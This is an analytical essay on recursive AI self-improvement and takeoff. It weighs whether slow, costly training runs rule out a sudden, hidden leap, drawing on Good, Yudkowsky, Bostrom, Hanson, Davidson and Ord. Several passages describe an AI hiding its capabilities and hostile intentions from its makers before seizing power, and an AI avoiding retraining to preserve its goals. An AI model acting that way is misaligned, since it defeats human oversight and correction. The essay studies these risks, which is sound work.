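# Retraining versus instant self-rewriting: does slow, costly and visible AI training rule out sudden, hidden self-improvement?

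## What the classical scenarios assumed and how AI systems are improved today

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help to make better AI systems, which then help to make still better ones. The idea dates from the 1960s, and many arguments that advanced AI could be dangerous depend on it, because if each system can build a more capable successor, AI might far surpass human ability before people have time to react. Writers on the subject call the rise from roughly human ability to far greater ability the takeoff.

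In the best-known self-improvement scenario, a program rewrites its own code and becomes vastly more capable within hours, at almost no cost and without anyone noticing. AI systems in 2026 instead gain most of their ability through training that a developer runs on a large cluster of chips. This takes weeks or months and a great deal of money, and the buildings that house the chips are hard to hide. Whether these differences make the original argument out of date depends on what it assumed, and it assumed less than the popular version suggests.

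### The loop, from Good to Bostrom

The statistician I. J. Good was the first to describe the loop, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), which later writers usually date to 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Good called it the last invention that humanity need ever make, provided that the machine is docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Quotations often drop this proviso, but Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* includes it.

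Good was thinking of a physical machine with its own hardware. He expected it to be "ultraparallel" (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*) and thought it more likely than not that someone would build it within the twentieth century. An earlier paper, Good (1962), is even further from the idea of a program that edits itself. In it, he suspected that programming techniques alone might not be enough, and that builders might have to include random-looking networks structured somewhat like a brain. People would then teach the machine how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Each round of improvement ends with a new machine being built, which is much closer to present practice than the scenarios that came next.

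Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, moved the self-improvement loop inside one program. He called such a program a seed AI, which he defined briefly in Foresight Institute's *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a published* as an AI that "can understand and rewrite its own source code". In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) took as the default case a single seed AI that becomes superintelligent and then reaches technologies such as nanotechnology by the quickest material route.

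Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treated self-improvement as an investment and asked what return a system gets when it uses its cognitive ability to improve that ability. He borrowed the symbol k from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces in a pile of uranium. The reaction dies out if k is below one and grows if k is above one. An AI with k below one improves itself a little and stalls. With k slightly above one, AI gradually speeds up the growth of the whole economy, and people have some chance to react. With k far above one and short delays between gains, a single AI could gain a large lead over everyone else. Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, argued over which of these outcomes to expect. Robin Hanson, an economist, held that bursts of mutual improvement among tools usually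 run out quickly.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the debate much of its vocabulary in *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's summary of his chapter on takeoff, reproduces the equation at its centre:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard it is to make the system smarter. While humans do the work, optimization power grows slowly. After a crossover point, which the study guide SuperSummary describes, the system contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does, so optimization power grows along with the intelligence it produces. If recalcitrance stays constant and optimization power is proportional to intelligence, the equation gives exponential growth. If recalcitrance falls as the system improves, growth is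 faster than exponential.

### Fast, cheap and hidden

Discussions of these texts often assume that improvement is fast, cheap and hidden all at once, but it can have some of these properties without the others. For example, a wartime crash programme can be fast even though it is enormously expensive and widely known within the government. A program that skims spare computing time can be cheap and hidden but make no progress for years.

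Good gave no timetable for the explosion. In 2001, Yudkowsky gave one of "weeks or hours to superintelligence". The phrase comes from a table of assumptions to design for, which he likened to a bridge engineer planning for ten times the expected traffic, most of it fifteen-ton trucks. But he also thought an ultrarapid takeoff was the most likely outcome. Twelve years later he gave a much wider range, writing that the stretch of self-improvement before superintelligence "might be months or years, or days or seconds".

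The 2013 argument does require that the AI can find large gains without any "long, unavoidable delay", such as the time it takes to build a chip factory. In Enrico Fermi's first reactor, a uranium pile built in 1942, the neutron multiplication factor k was 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. It rose that slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons arrive late, from the further breakdown of fission products. If the prompt neutrons, which fission releases immediately, had given the same k on their own, Yudkowsky notes, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. Growth would have been more than a thousand times faster with the same return per cycle. Yudkowsky offered the pile as a warm-up and said he was not arguing by analogy, but the distinction between return and delay carries over well to training. A long training run delays the point at which a system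 benefits from an improvement, so it can slow self-improvement without reducing the return on each cycle.

Bostrom's equation has no term for such a delay. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) makes it central and calls it generation time, the time needed for one cycle of AI improving AI. Its main mathematical result is that growth can approach a vertical asymptote, with ability passing every finite level by some fixed date, only if the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero. A minimum length for training runs would therefore rule out an asymptote, but growth could still outpace every exponential.

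Bostrom classed a takeoff as fast if it takes minutes to days, moderate if it takes months or years, and slow if it takes decades or centuries. *Superintelligence 6* adds that the length affects which responses are feasible. If each round of self-improvement takes three months and five rounds are enough, the takeoff lasts fifteen months, which is moderate on this scale. According to SuperSummary, Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff more probable than a slow one, so a takeoff at the pace of present training runs would still be within the range he considered more likely.

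Speed also determines which project wins, and a delay weakens this part of the classical picture more. Yudkowsky expected one project to leave all others behind, because a sharp enough spike in ability would turn a seven-day lead over the nearest competitor into a large gap. If each round of improvement takes three months, seven days is less than a tenth of a round. To leave the others behind, the leader would need a longer head start or a much larger gain per round.

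These texts rely little on self-improvement being cheap. Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to be very expensive. Yudkowsky cared about cost mainly because slow investments are bad ones. He pointed out that an investment that returns a hundredfold in a year is far worse than one that returns 1.001-fold in an hour, if the investor can reinvest the gains each time. (The hourly return compounds to roughly 6,300-fold over a year.) He therefore expected an AI to work on its own code first, then rent or steal computing power, and leave chip factories for much later. For this to work, the AI must get the resources soon, but they need not be cheap. One way he imagined the process starting was with somebody rich applying an unprecedented amount of computing power to existing algorithms, which would be expensive and hard to hide.

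Bostrom's counterpart is the "overhang", a surplus of existing hardware or knowledge that a new system can draw on at once. A cluster that a developer has already built and paid for could serve as an overhang, whatever it cost. High costs limit how many actors can start the loop and how often they can repeat it, but they do not make the loop impossible.

The classical scenarios depend much less on concealment than on speed, except in Bostrom's book. Good's argument does not use concealment. In 2001 Yudkowsky advised designers to assume that an AI "would probably succeed in hiding unFriendly cognition if it tried", meaning thoughts hostile to human interests. This claim is about the system's internal thinking, so the size or visibility of the computer hardly affects it. In 2013 Yudkowsky deliberately set monitoring aside to avoid a circular debate, in which one person dismisses an intelligence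 explosion because monitors would stop it and then, when someone doubts the monitors, dismisses that concern because an explosion is impossible. He wrote that he was greatly uncertain what signs of competence the AI would give or how its builders would react.

Bostrom's account of how an AI might take power does depend on concealment. It has four phases. Researchers create a seed AI; the seed AI improves itself until it is superintelligent; it plans in secret; and it acts openly. The secret planning comes after the main burst of self-improvement, and during it the AI has to hide from its makers how capable it has become and what it intends to do. Someone could know exactly when a training run started and how much electricity it used without learning either of these things.

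Good's argument requires only that each round of self-improvement keeps leading to further improvement. Yudkowsky's requires this loop to be fast, and low cost matters only to the extent that it makes the loop faster. Bostrom's takeover scenario requires a period of concealment, but his equation does not.

### How developers make a model

A current AI model is a neural network, a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions or trillions of numbers called weights. Programmers write the training code, not the weights themselves. This code is tiny by comparison and specifies the network's structure, the data it will be trained on, a measure of error and a rule for reducing that error. A training run is one continuous computation that sets or changes the weights according to this code.

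At each step of the run the computer takes a batch of data, works out what the model predicts, measures the error and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. In its simplest form the rule is

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t))

where θ(t) is the full list of weights at step t, L is the error, ∇L is the slope of the error with respect to each weight, and η is a small number that sets the size of the shift. Real training code uses more elaborate rules, but they share one feature that matters for this subject. Step 1,001 starts from the weights that step 1,000 left behind. The computer cannot do all the steps at once, and extra chips help only by making each step quicker or larger, up to a point.

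Developers usually begin with pretraining, which is usually the largest stage. In pretraining, the model learns to predict very large amounts of data. A language model, for example, learns to predict the next fragment of a text. All later training is called post-training. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as good answers to questions. It also includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training code adjusts its weights according to a score.

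AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind developed in 2017, shows reinforcement learning in its purest form. It used no data from human games of Go and learned by playing itself millions of times. Within days, it could defeat earlier versions that had already beaten the best human players, according to Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* This improvement was sudden by any ordinary standard, and it came from a training run. But AI research lacks the automatic, perfectly accurate score that Go provides at the end of every game.

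People measure training compute in total FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and chip speed in FLOP per second. A frontier run, one of the largest of its day, takes on the order of 10^26 FLOP or more. At 10^15 FLOP per second, 10^26 FLOP would take one chip about 3,000 years, or 100,000 chips about twelve days if they never had to wait. In practice, runs take longer because chips spend a good deal of time waiting for data and for each other.

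The finished model works with an ordinary program that passes it instructions, lets it search files or run code, stores notes for later and controls when it tries again. Codex and Claude Code, the coding tools that OpenAI and Anthropic sell, each combine a model with such a program.

### Why an edit takes minutes and its effect takes a run

If an engineer, or an AI system doing an engineer's job, finds a better rule for adjusting a model's weights, changing the training code may take ten lines and five minutes. This doesn't change the existing model's abilities, because the old rule produced its weights. Someone has to start a new training run with the new code, either from the beginning or from a saved point, and wait. Testing whether the new rule is better also takes computing time, since the usual method is to train smaller models with it and compare the results.

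For a seed AI this gap hardly exists. Its ability is in source code that it can read, so a good edit improves it directly. In a neural network, the training recipe is readable, but most of the ability is in the weights, which no one can yet read the way they read code. A program could overwrite the weights in seconds, but it would need to know which of a trillion numbers to change, and by how much, to make the model better at thinking in general. Training is the only method that reliably finds those changes at scale.

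In *Seed AI milestones*, a mailing-list message, Yudkowsky called learning a weak form of self-improvement, because an outside process does the improving and does not itself get stronger in the meantime. He reserved the term strong self-improvement for systems that deliberately modify their own cognitive content or source code. By that standard, a single training run is weak self-improvement, however large it is. Strong self-improvement appears only across runs, when a model helps to write the code that trains its successor. In 2001, Yudkowsky also listed assumptions that a careful designer should not rely on, including that an AI would have "self-opaque neural nets" and lack the skill to rewrite its own goals. He knew that AI might turn out roughly as it has, and he considered that the less worrying case.

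Some improvements don't need a large training run. A change to the program around the model takes effect as soon as someone saves it. For example, the same weights can solve harder problems if the program lets the model test its answers and start over. Better code for running a finished model immediately makes that model faster or cheaper, which matters if thousands of copies are doing research. Fine-tuning does need a training run, but usually a far smaller one than pretraining. These routes fit one of the conditions in Yudkowsky's scenario, large gains from better use of the computing power the AI already has. How large the gains can be without changing most of the weights is disputed.

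People are also still involved in improving AI, though their role is changing. In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that "we are not yet at 'self-improving AI'" but at AI that improves bits of the next AI with increasing autonomy. Scientific American, which quotes him, reported that systems of that time still relied on humans to set goals, design experiments and judge which changes counted as progress. By August 2026, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* described leading companies as increasingly talking about giving an AI system more of the work of designing and building its successor. The paper uses the term recursive self-improvement broadly, covering both an AI that edits its own files and one that builds an entirely new system, including cases where humans still do nearly all the work. Recursive self-improvement is already happening under that definition,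 but very little of how models improve today fits the narrower one, in which a program rewrites itself and is better a moment later.

### The question and four answers to it

Retraining is slow, costly and visible, which counts against the claims above that self-improvement would be fast, cheap and hidden. Each property may rule out the matching claim or only weaken it. It rules out the claim if the claim cannot be true while developers improve AI through training runs. It weakens the claim if the claim could still be true, but is less likely or holds in a milder form, such as a takeoff that lasts a year instead of a week. People who agree about the technology often disagree about whether the danger depends on that claim at all.

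There are four views on this question. The first is that slow and costly retraining rules out a sudden, secret leap, because every large gain requires a long and expensive computation on somebody else's chips. The second is that retraining slows self-improvement but does not stop it, because AI systems can look for better algorithms that make each run shorter, cheaper or more productive. The third accepts that present methods rule out a sudden jump, but holds that a different learning method, possibly one discovered by AI, could make it possible again. The fourth is that speed alone is enough to make a takeoff dangerous, because even one that lasts a year or two in plain sight could move faster than governments and companies can respond.

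## The view that slow and costly retraining removes the premise

People who think that retraining rules out a sudden, secret leap rarely set out the whole argument in one place. Assembled from its parts, it runs as follows:

1. Large gains in ability need new weights.
2. New weights need long training runs.
3. Long training runs need large clusters of chips.
4. Large clusters need a great deal of money and electricity, and the agreement of many people.
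5. So no single AI system can leap far ahead of the others without anyone noticing.

The first four steps limit how often anyone can attempt a large improvement, and who can afford to, but they don't limit how large the improvement can be. A four-month run could in principle yield a model far better than every other. So the argument also needs a reason to expect that no single run, or short series of runs, will bring an enormous gain. Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky's opponent in the 2008 debate, gives one that doesn't depend on how neural networks learn.

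### Hanson's case against a local leap

In *Foom Debate, Again*, Hanson rejects a claim he attributes to Yudkowsky, that a cheap, unnoticed "small project machine in a basement" could change its own mental architecture and, in perhaps a weekend, become able to take over the world. Yudkowsky's own definition of foom, quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, requires a local increase in capability over "weeks or hours" that leaves one AI far smarter than anything else around. It does not mention cost or secrecy, so an argument against the basement scenario may not rule out foom as Yudkowsky defines it.

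Hanson treats the supposed leap as a sudden, lasting rise in the growth rate of the world's overall capacity. He counts three such rises in the last few million years: the arrival of humans, farming and industry. Over the same period, dozens of other factors that affect growth came and went. AI systems' ability to redesign minds would be one more such factor, so he thinks it unlikely to cause a fourth rise unless there is some special reason to expect it. He adds that the gains from the three rises were shared more equally each time, and that all three seem to have come mainly from better ways of sharing innovations. If a fourth followed this pattern, no single project would keep the gains for itself.

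He calls this evidence "useful if weak", which seems right, since three events are little evidence about the chance of a fourth. Yudkowsky complained that anyone can pick a favourite historical comparison and refuse to consider others. He also thought the relevant precedents were changes in the basic structure of whatever does the improving, such as the origin of natural selection. Present training methods weaken that reply somewhat, because an AI that writes better training code for its successor is doing something closer to ordinary research and development than to editing its own mind.

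Hanson fills the gap with his other argument, which concerns whether progress is "lumpy", meaning that it comes in a few large chunks instead of many small ones. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he points out that academic progress, measured by citations, isn't lumpy in any field, and that most innovation consists of many little things and a few bigger ones. A forum post, *Robin Hanson asks why not wait on AI risk*, quotes a later passage in which he observes that recent machine learning systems seem fairly close to each other in ability and are improving gradually. If each training run adds a modest amount and rivals are doing similar runs, no single run puts its owner far ahead.

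Citations are a rough guide here, because they measure how much attention a paper gets and not how much ability its idea adds. Measurements of training give a more direct test, with a mixed result. As training compute C grows, a model's prediction error L falls roughly as a power law:

L ∝ C^(−α)

If α is 0.05, for illustration, ten times the compute lowers the error by about 11%, and halving the error takes about a million times the compute. Even this gradual progress in prediction could produce a fairly abrupt gain in the ability to do research, because research involves long chains of steps and small changes in reliability compound. If any mistake is fatal, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a hundred-step task about 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds about 90% of the time. Hanson's picture of small steps may therefore be right about the error but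 wrong about the research ability that matters here.

Hanson accepts that growth could become extremely fast. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes him as expecting, if past trends continue, a transition sometime in the next few centuries that lasts roughly a decade. After it, the world economy might double every few months, compared with about every fifteen years now. He objects to the idea that one system would do this alone and without much warning. Some of his supporting views now look wrong, though his argument about lumpiness doesn't depend on them. AI Impacts reports that he thought AI was at least a century away and that he saw the boom at the time as no different from earlier ones.

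### Why a network is hard to edit and slow to replace

The claim that large gains need new weights rests on how neural networks are trained. Training searches for weights that work, and nothing in the search favours separating the network into parts with distinct functions. A network stores its methods and its knowledge in the same weights, whereas a conventional program keeps its instructions apart from its data, so someone reading the code can improve a faulty routine without understanding all the data.

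Some sceptics of fast takeoff go further and argue that an AI able to read a trillion weights and redesign them by hand would already be far beyond human ability. It would have become dangerous well before then, so classical self-editing could not be what made it dangerous. This is plausible, but it assumes that other dangerous abilities arrive before the ability to redesign weights, and no one has shown that they must.

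AI may also learn to predict what an edit to the weights would do, much as it learned to predict how proteins fold. The usual answer is that finding a helpful edit requires measuring the network's errors on examples and working out how each weight contributes to them. Training already does this computation, so predicting the effects of edits may save little.

If each new model needs a new training run, each generation takes at least as long as that run, even if the research between runs takes no time. Searching over many designs is also expensive. Training 2,000 candidate models at $2 million each would cost $4 billion before the developer began a full-sized run of the best one. Testing designs on small models costs less, but a design that works at small scale may not work as well at full scale.

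### Lambert on the people who control the chips

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, defends a version of the step about money and consent in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* (2026). He accepts that AI models are already improving AI development. But he thinks this will become an explosion only if models can keep producing better models, each round brings a bigger gain than the last, and the process doesn't lose efficiency as it goes on. He expects friction to break all three conditions, and progress to look more linear than exponential in retrospect.

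Part of the friction comes from the research itself. An AI agent with access to chips can already lower one measured error by trial and improvement, but a model that scores better isn't always more useful. Lambert says over 90% of the difficulty of good post-training is in the last 1 to 3% of performance, where a gain in one area can easily cause damage elsewhere. Adding more agents doesn't speed up research in proportion, because similar agents tend to propose similar ideas and someone has to direct them. He suggests that a researcher can make good use of three or four agents and that some people can manage thirty or forty, but that few could think of three hundred tasks a day.

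He illustrates the limit with Amdahl's law, a formula from computer design. If a fraction p of the work becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Speeding up half the work a hundredfold makes the whole job just under twice as fast, while speeding up 99% of it by the same factor makes the job about fifty times as fast. Amdahl's law therefore implies that automation will have small effects only if a substantial part of the work is hard to speed up. Training runs may be such a part. If the final run takes three months of a twelve-month cycle, and AI reduces the time for everything else to zero, the cycle still takes three months, a quarter of its original length.

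Lambert's last friction is that people decide who gets computing power. He thinks a company might let AI systems make local improvements that cost less than a million dollars a day, but he considers it unlikely that one would set aside billions of dollars of computing power for them to run experiments from start to finish. He also says this friction is not substantial, and it does look like the easiest one to remove, because executives may choose differently if they come to trust the systems or a rival seems to be pulling ahead.

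Lambert's account also undercuts part of Hanson's. Lambert sees two or perhaps three companies consolidating into an oligopoly, with access to the best models and the resources to build the next ones. Expensive training shuts out the basement project, but it also makes the gains less likely to spread as equally as they did after the industrial revolution. Lambert draws a conclusion about speed, but he does not claim that outsiders would see each step. He expects a few years of "lossy" self-improvement, with socially destabilising effects.

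### Narayanan and Kapoor on bottlenecks

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject fast takeoff on broader grounds. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but which they still count as normal technologies. Because they reject fast takeoff, they saw no need to plan for a world further ahead than the one they describe. They present the essay as a worldview rather than a defence of a proposition, and they deliberately leave many counterarguments unanswered, so it supports the five-step argument less than its prominence might suggest.

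AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the team behind the AI 2027 scenario, expects AI to enter a loop of recursive self-improvement within two to ten years and to come out capable enough that the limits Narayanan and Kapoor describe no longer matter. The reply assumes that the loop will run, which is the point in dispute, and refers readers to the team's separate forecasts on that question.

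In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) and their collaborators gave AI agents the main research questions from two unpublished AI papers, along with thousands of dollars in credits and computing power and six days to work. The papers' original authors reviewed what the agents had written and rejected both attempts. The team spent over a hundred hours reading the agents' logs. The agents had proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but quickly dropped them on the basis of poor or synthetic data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day. When AI reviewers criticised the work, the agents mostly added caveats. Both runs ended with more than half of the credits unspent.

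The researchers acknowledge that two papers are a very small sample and that the reviewers knew AI had written them. The failure is also limited evidence about retraining. An agent that stops with half its budget left is held back by poor judgement rather than a shortage of chips. A later model with better judgement would remove this barrier, even if training runs took as long as before. Narayanan and Kapoor say that other bottlenecks may follow, such as computing power or data from real-world experiments. They accept that if the bottlenecks to automated research prove easy to overcome, "we should expect dramatic returns to AI progress". They also expect quick progress wherever success is easy to check, such as in the efficiency of AI systems.

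### Source code and compiled code

The most direct objection to the five-step argument is that an AI could improve itself by rewriting the code used to build and run it, without editing its weights directly. Programmers can improve a program even though people mostly can't read its machine instructions, because they edit the readable source code and a program called a compiler translates it into new instructions. In this comparison, the weights are the machine instructions, and the source is the code that defines the network, gathers its data, trains it and puts the finished model to use. An AI that is good at programming could rewrite all of this code, so Yudkowsky's argument would still apply with little change.

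Comparing training to compiling refutes the claim that neural networks can't take part in recursive self-improvement. It gives much weaker support to the idea of a leap within hours, because compiling an ordinary program takes seconds or minutes, while training a frontier model takes weeks or months on a cluster that someone else may want to use.

Training can also fail in ways that compiling doesn't. A working compiler preserves the meaning of the source, so a programmer who fixes a routine can be fairly sure what the new program will do. But a change to training that helped in small tests may do nothing at full scale, or may make the model better at mathematics and worse at following instructions. Sometimes the error stops falling halfway through and the developer has to go back to a saved point. An AI's idea for improving itself can be judged only after someone has paid for the run, and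 a bad idea takes as long to test as a good one.

An AI with goals of its own might also have reason not to start a training run, because it could not be sure that retraining would preserve those goals. This is only a weak deterrent, since human developers face much the same uncertainty about a successor's goals and train it anyway.

The reply about slow compilation does not apply to the code that runs a finished model, because changes to that code take effect at once. The five-step argument relies on the assumption, given without support, that an AI can gain little ability by changing it.

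### What the view would have to concede

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) lists several ways AI systems now help improve themselves. They revise their own outputs, adapt the programs around them while in use, train on data they have generated, and increasingly conduct AI research. Revising an output or adapting the surrounding program can be done without changing the weights. Training on generated data changes them, but the run can be short. If such methods, or post-training in general, turned out to produce large gains within days, the claim that new weights need long runs would fail. The steps about clusters and consent would also fail, since a developer's staff can start many small runs without asking the board. Holders of the view would then have to argue that small runs bring small gains, and their main evidence would be Lambert's description of how hard post-training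 is.

Better algorithms would weaken a different step in the argument, the claim that training runs take a long time. Suppose human or AI researchers find a method that reaches the same ability with a tenth of the computation. A ninety-day run would then take nine days on the same cluster, or ninety days on a cluster a tenth of the size. A second gain of that size would cut the run on the original cluster to less than a day. Defenders of the view would have to concede that long runs are a feature of current methods and not a permanent barrier. They could still reply that finding such methods takes experiments, which also use computing power.

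Secrecy inside companies affects the words "without anyone noticing" in the conclusion. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes AI systems as increasingly integral to the research pipeline at leading AI companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff went from writing all the code themselves, to copying short snippets from chatbots, to using agents that write and edit entire files. Outsiders know this largely because companies choose to tell them. If a developer kept quiet about a gain in research ability, hundreds of its staff might know while governments and rivals did not. Defenders of the view would then have to concede that a leap could be hidden from everyone outside the company.

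## The view that retraining slows self-improvement but does not stop it

People who hold the second view accept that retraining delays each round of self-improvement, but they deny that the delay is constant. In the five-step argument, the length of a training run is fixed. Once AI systems do AI research, however, they can work on shortening the runs, so a loop that begins with three-month runs may not keep them for long. Several people who hold this view have tried to calculate how much the delay matters.

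Most of these calculations concern a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up AI progress by improving software while the stock of chips stays roughly fixed. This is a hard case for self-improvement because only better software can shorten a training run.

### Six doublings instead of five

Tom Davidson addresses the retraining objection in *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (March 2025), a rough research note published by Forethought. He first asks how many times software must double before the pace of software progress itself doubles. The lower this number, N, the faster progress accelerates. His median estimate for N once AI has fully automated AI research is about five, though he thinks it could be as low as two or higher than ten. If N is five and software initially doubles every month, it doubles every half-month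 after five doublings and roughly every week after ten.

That estimate leaves out retraining. To include it, Davidson splits progress into two steps, improving the software and then training a new model with it. The overall pace doubles only if both steps take half as long. Five doublings of software are enough to halve the research step. Halving the training step takes a sixth. Normally a developer would use that twofold gain in training efficiency to train a smarter model with the same computation, but here it trains an equally smart model with half the computation, in half the time. Because the sixth doubling doesn't make the AI more capable, retraining raises the number of software doublings needed from N to N + 1.

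Progress still accelerates with retraining, but the acceleration takes 1/N longer, where N is the number of times software must double before the pace of progress doubles. If N is five, the acceleration takes about 20% longer. If software had to double only once, retraining would raise that to twice, and the acceleration would take twice as long. Retraining therefore slows the near-instant takeoffs of the classical texts much more than it slows Davidson's median case.

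Davidson's calculation also weakens part of the argument from Amdahl's law, which treated the length of a training run as fixed. In his calculation, the developer keeps shortening it. Training was already the smaller part of the cycle in early 2025, when he estimated that runs took about three months, compared with one to two years between frontier models. He also assumes that research and training happen one after the other. He probably overstates the delay here, because a developer can keep looking for better algorithms during a run.

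### Five months, ten or sixteen

Davidson's other method, a pair of simple spreadsheets, gives a much larger delay. He assumes a developer has just trained an AI that can do all AI research, in a 100-day run of 10^29 FLOP. Algorithms are already improving about ten times faster than in 2025, with efficiency doubling roughly every month. In the spreadsheet without retraining, all the chips from that run are now used for research, and every improvement immediately makes the AI more productive. In the spreadsheet with retraining, half of the computing power goes to research and half to continually training the model with the best algorithms found so far. Some of the slowdown therefore comes from having less computing power for research.

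Both spreadsheets calculate the time until software becomes infinitely good, though Davidson expects progress to run into some limit first. The calculation reaches infinity in a finite time because each doubling is shorter than the last. With N at three, each doubling takes about 79% as long as the one before it (2^(−1/3) ≈ 0.79), so if the first takes a little over a month, all the infinitely many doublings together take about five months.

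The table gives the number of months to infinity for different values of N.

| N | No retraining | Retraining, initial run of 30 days | Retraining, initial run of 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 2 | 3 | not given | 10 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Retraining makes the explosion last more than three times as long if the initial training run took 100 days, and about twice as long if it took 30. Davidson concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish within ten months unless training runs already take a month or less when it starts. He allows a large exception for post-training improvements and gains in the efficiency of running finished models, which he did not model and which could make a very fast takeoff possible without retraining from scratch.

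In this spreadsheet, the AI improves during the 100 days instead of waiting for them to pass. Its productivity rises in proportion to its total effective training, which is all its training computation so far, weighted by the efficiency of the algorithms used at the time. At first, new training is small compared with the 100 days already in the total. The total reaches 1.6 times its starting value after 60 days, 2.5 times after 100 days and 13 times after 200 days. (Davidson's text gives the last gain as a hundredfold, but his table has thirteenfold, which fits the other figures.) With a shorter initial run, new training outweighs the old sooner, so the AI starts improving sooner.

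Despite the note's title, this spreadsheet does not model training from scratch, because new training always adds to the old. Davidson credits Ege Erdil with a version in which developers train every new model from scratch, but gives no results from it. Those developers would have to wait for each run to finish before using the new model, and the sixteen months do not include that delay.

Davidson's two methods disagree because they make different assumptions about how long training runs took in the past. The calculation that turns five doublings into six assumes the developer has been shortening its runs all along. If run length had halved every time the pace of progress doubled, a 100-day run would have shrunk to about ten days by the time progress was ten times faster. In the spreadsheet, progress is ten times faster but the last run still took 100 days. Davidson considers the spreadsheet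 the better guide if AI automates research suddenly, before anyone has shortened training, and the simple calculation better if automation comes gradually. People who expect a sudden jump in AI's ability to do research therefore have more reason than others to expect retraining to slow the progress that follows.

### Ord on the length of a cycle

Neither of Davidson's methods limits how short training can get. Toby Ord, of Oxford University's Martin AI Governance Initiative, examined what happens if there is a limit. He wrote *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the paper that makes generation time central.

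Many models of an intelligence explosion use a differential equation such as

dA/dt = kA^r

where A is the AI's capability, k is a constant and r sets how strongly capability feeds back into progress. If r is greater than one, A becomes infinite on a definite date. The equation allows this because it lets every tiny improvement help immediately with the next one. Ord replaces it with a loop that has to finish before its gains count. If A_n is capability after n cycles, then

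A_(n+1) = A_n + f(A_n)

where f(A_n) is the gain from the next cycle. Suppose that every cycle takes three months. Only eight cycles fit into two years, and each adds a finite amount, so capability after two years is finite however large the gains are. The same reasoning works for any fixed cycle length and any date. With f(A) = A², for example, the differential equation would reach infinity, while the loop gives doubly exponential growth, in which the exponent itself grows exponentially. That is extraordinarily fast, but there is no date on which it becomes infinite.

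For infinite growth the cycles must get shorter. Let T_n be the length of the nth cycle and ΔA_n the capability it adds. Ord's theorem is that A becomes infinite by some finite date if and only if

T_1 + T_2 + T_3 + … is finite, and

ΔA_1 + ΔA_2 + ΔA_3 + … is infinite.

Infinitely many cycles must fit into a finite time. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes involve infinitely many steps. The gains must also add up to more than any limit, which he calls the boundlessness condition.

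In Ord's model, capability becomes infinite by a finite date only if the total length of the cycles is finite and capability grows without limit over them. Whether this happens depends almost entirely on how fast the cycles shorten. If they last 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their total length has no limit, so capability never becomes infinite by a finite date, even if each cycle multiplies it by 2^A. If they shrink only slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01, infinitely many fit into a finite time, and adding just 1/n to capability in the nth cycle is enough to make it infinite.

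A minimum cycle length can slow growth without stopping it, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose capability doubles in every cycle, and the cycles last 12 months, then 6, 3, 1.5 and so on. The lengths add up to 24 months, so infinitely many cycles fit into two years and capability becomes infinite. If no cycle can be shorter than three months, only four fit into the two years (12, 6, 3 and 3 months), and capability rises 16-fold. It then rises another 16-fold in each later year, reaching 256 times its original level after three years. If every cycle had lasted 12 months, capability would have risen only eightfold in those three years.

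The halving pattern comes from Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 imagined AI systems doing the research that kept doubling the speed of computers. Faster computers would in turn speed up the AI systems. If one doubling took two years, the next would take one year and the one after that six months, and speed would become infinite after four years. Ord treats this as an instructive model that could not happen in practice, partly because each new generation of chips takes time to produce.

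Ord considers a minimum cycle length very likely for AI in general. The loops through which AI could improve AI take decades for a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips, months for better pretraining, and seconds for changes to the program around a model. Changing only the program avoids retraining, but Ord expects improvement from this loop to run out quickly because the program is a tiny part of what makes an AI good at research. He gives no measurements to support this, and the five-step argument relied on much the same assumption.

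Ord thinks that if cycles have a minimum length, an intelligence explosion might go through several phases. While people do all the research, capability grows exponentially at the usual rate. As AI takes over more of the work, the cycles shorten and the growth rate rises. Once the cycles cannot get any shorter, growth settles into a new, much steeper exponential, provided that each cycle still multiplies capability by the same factor. Later, growth levels off as capability approaches a ceiling. On this account, the minimum cycle length determines how steep the new exponential is but does not prevent the acceleration that leads to it.

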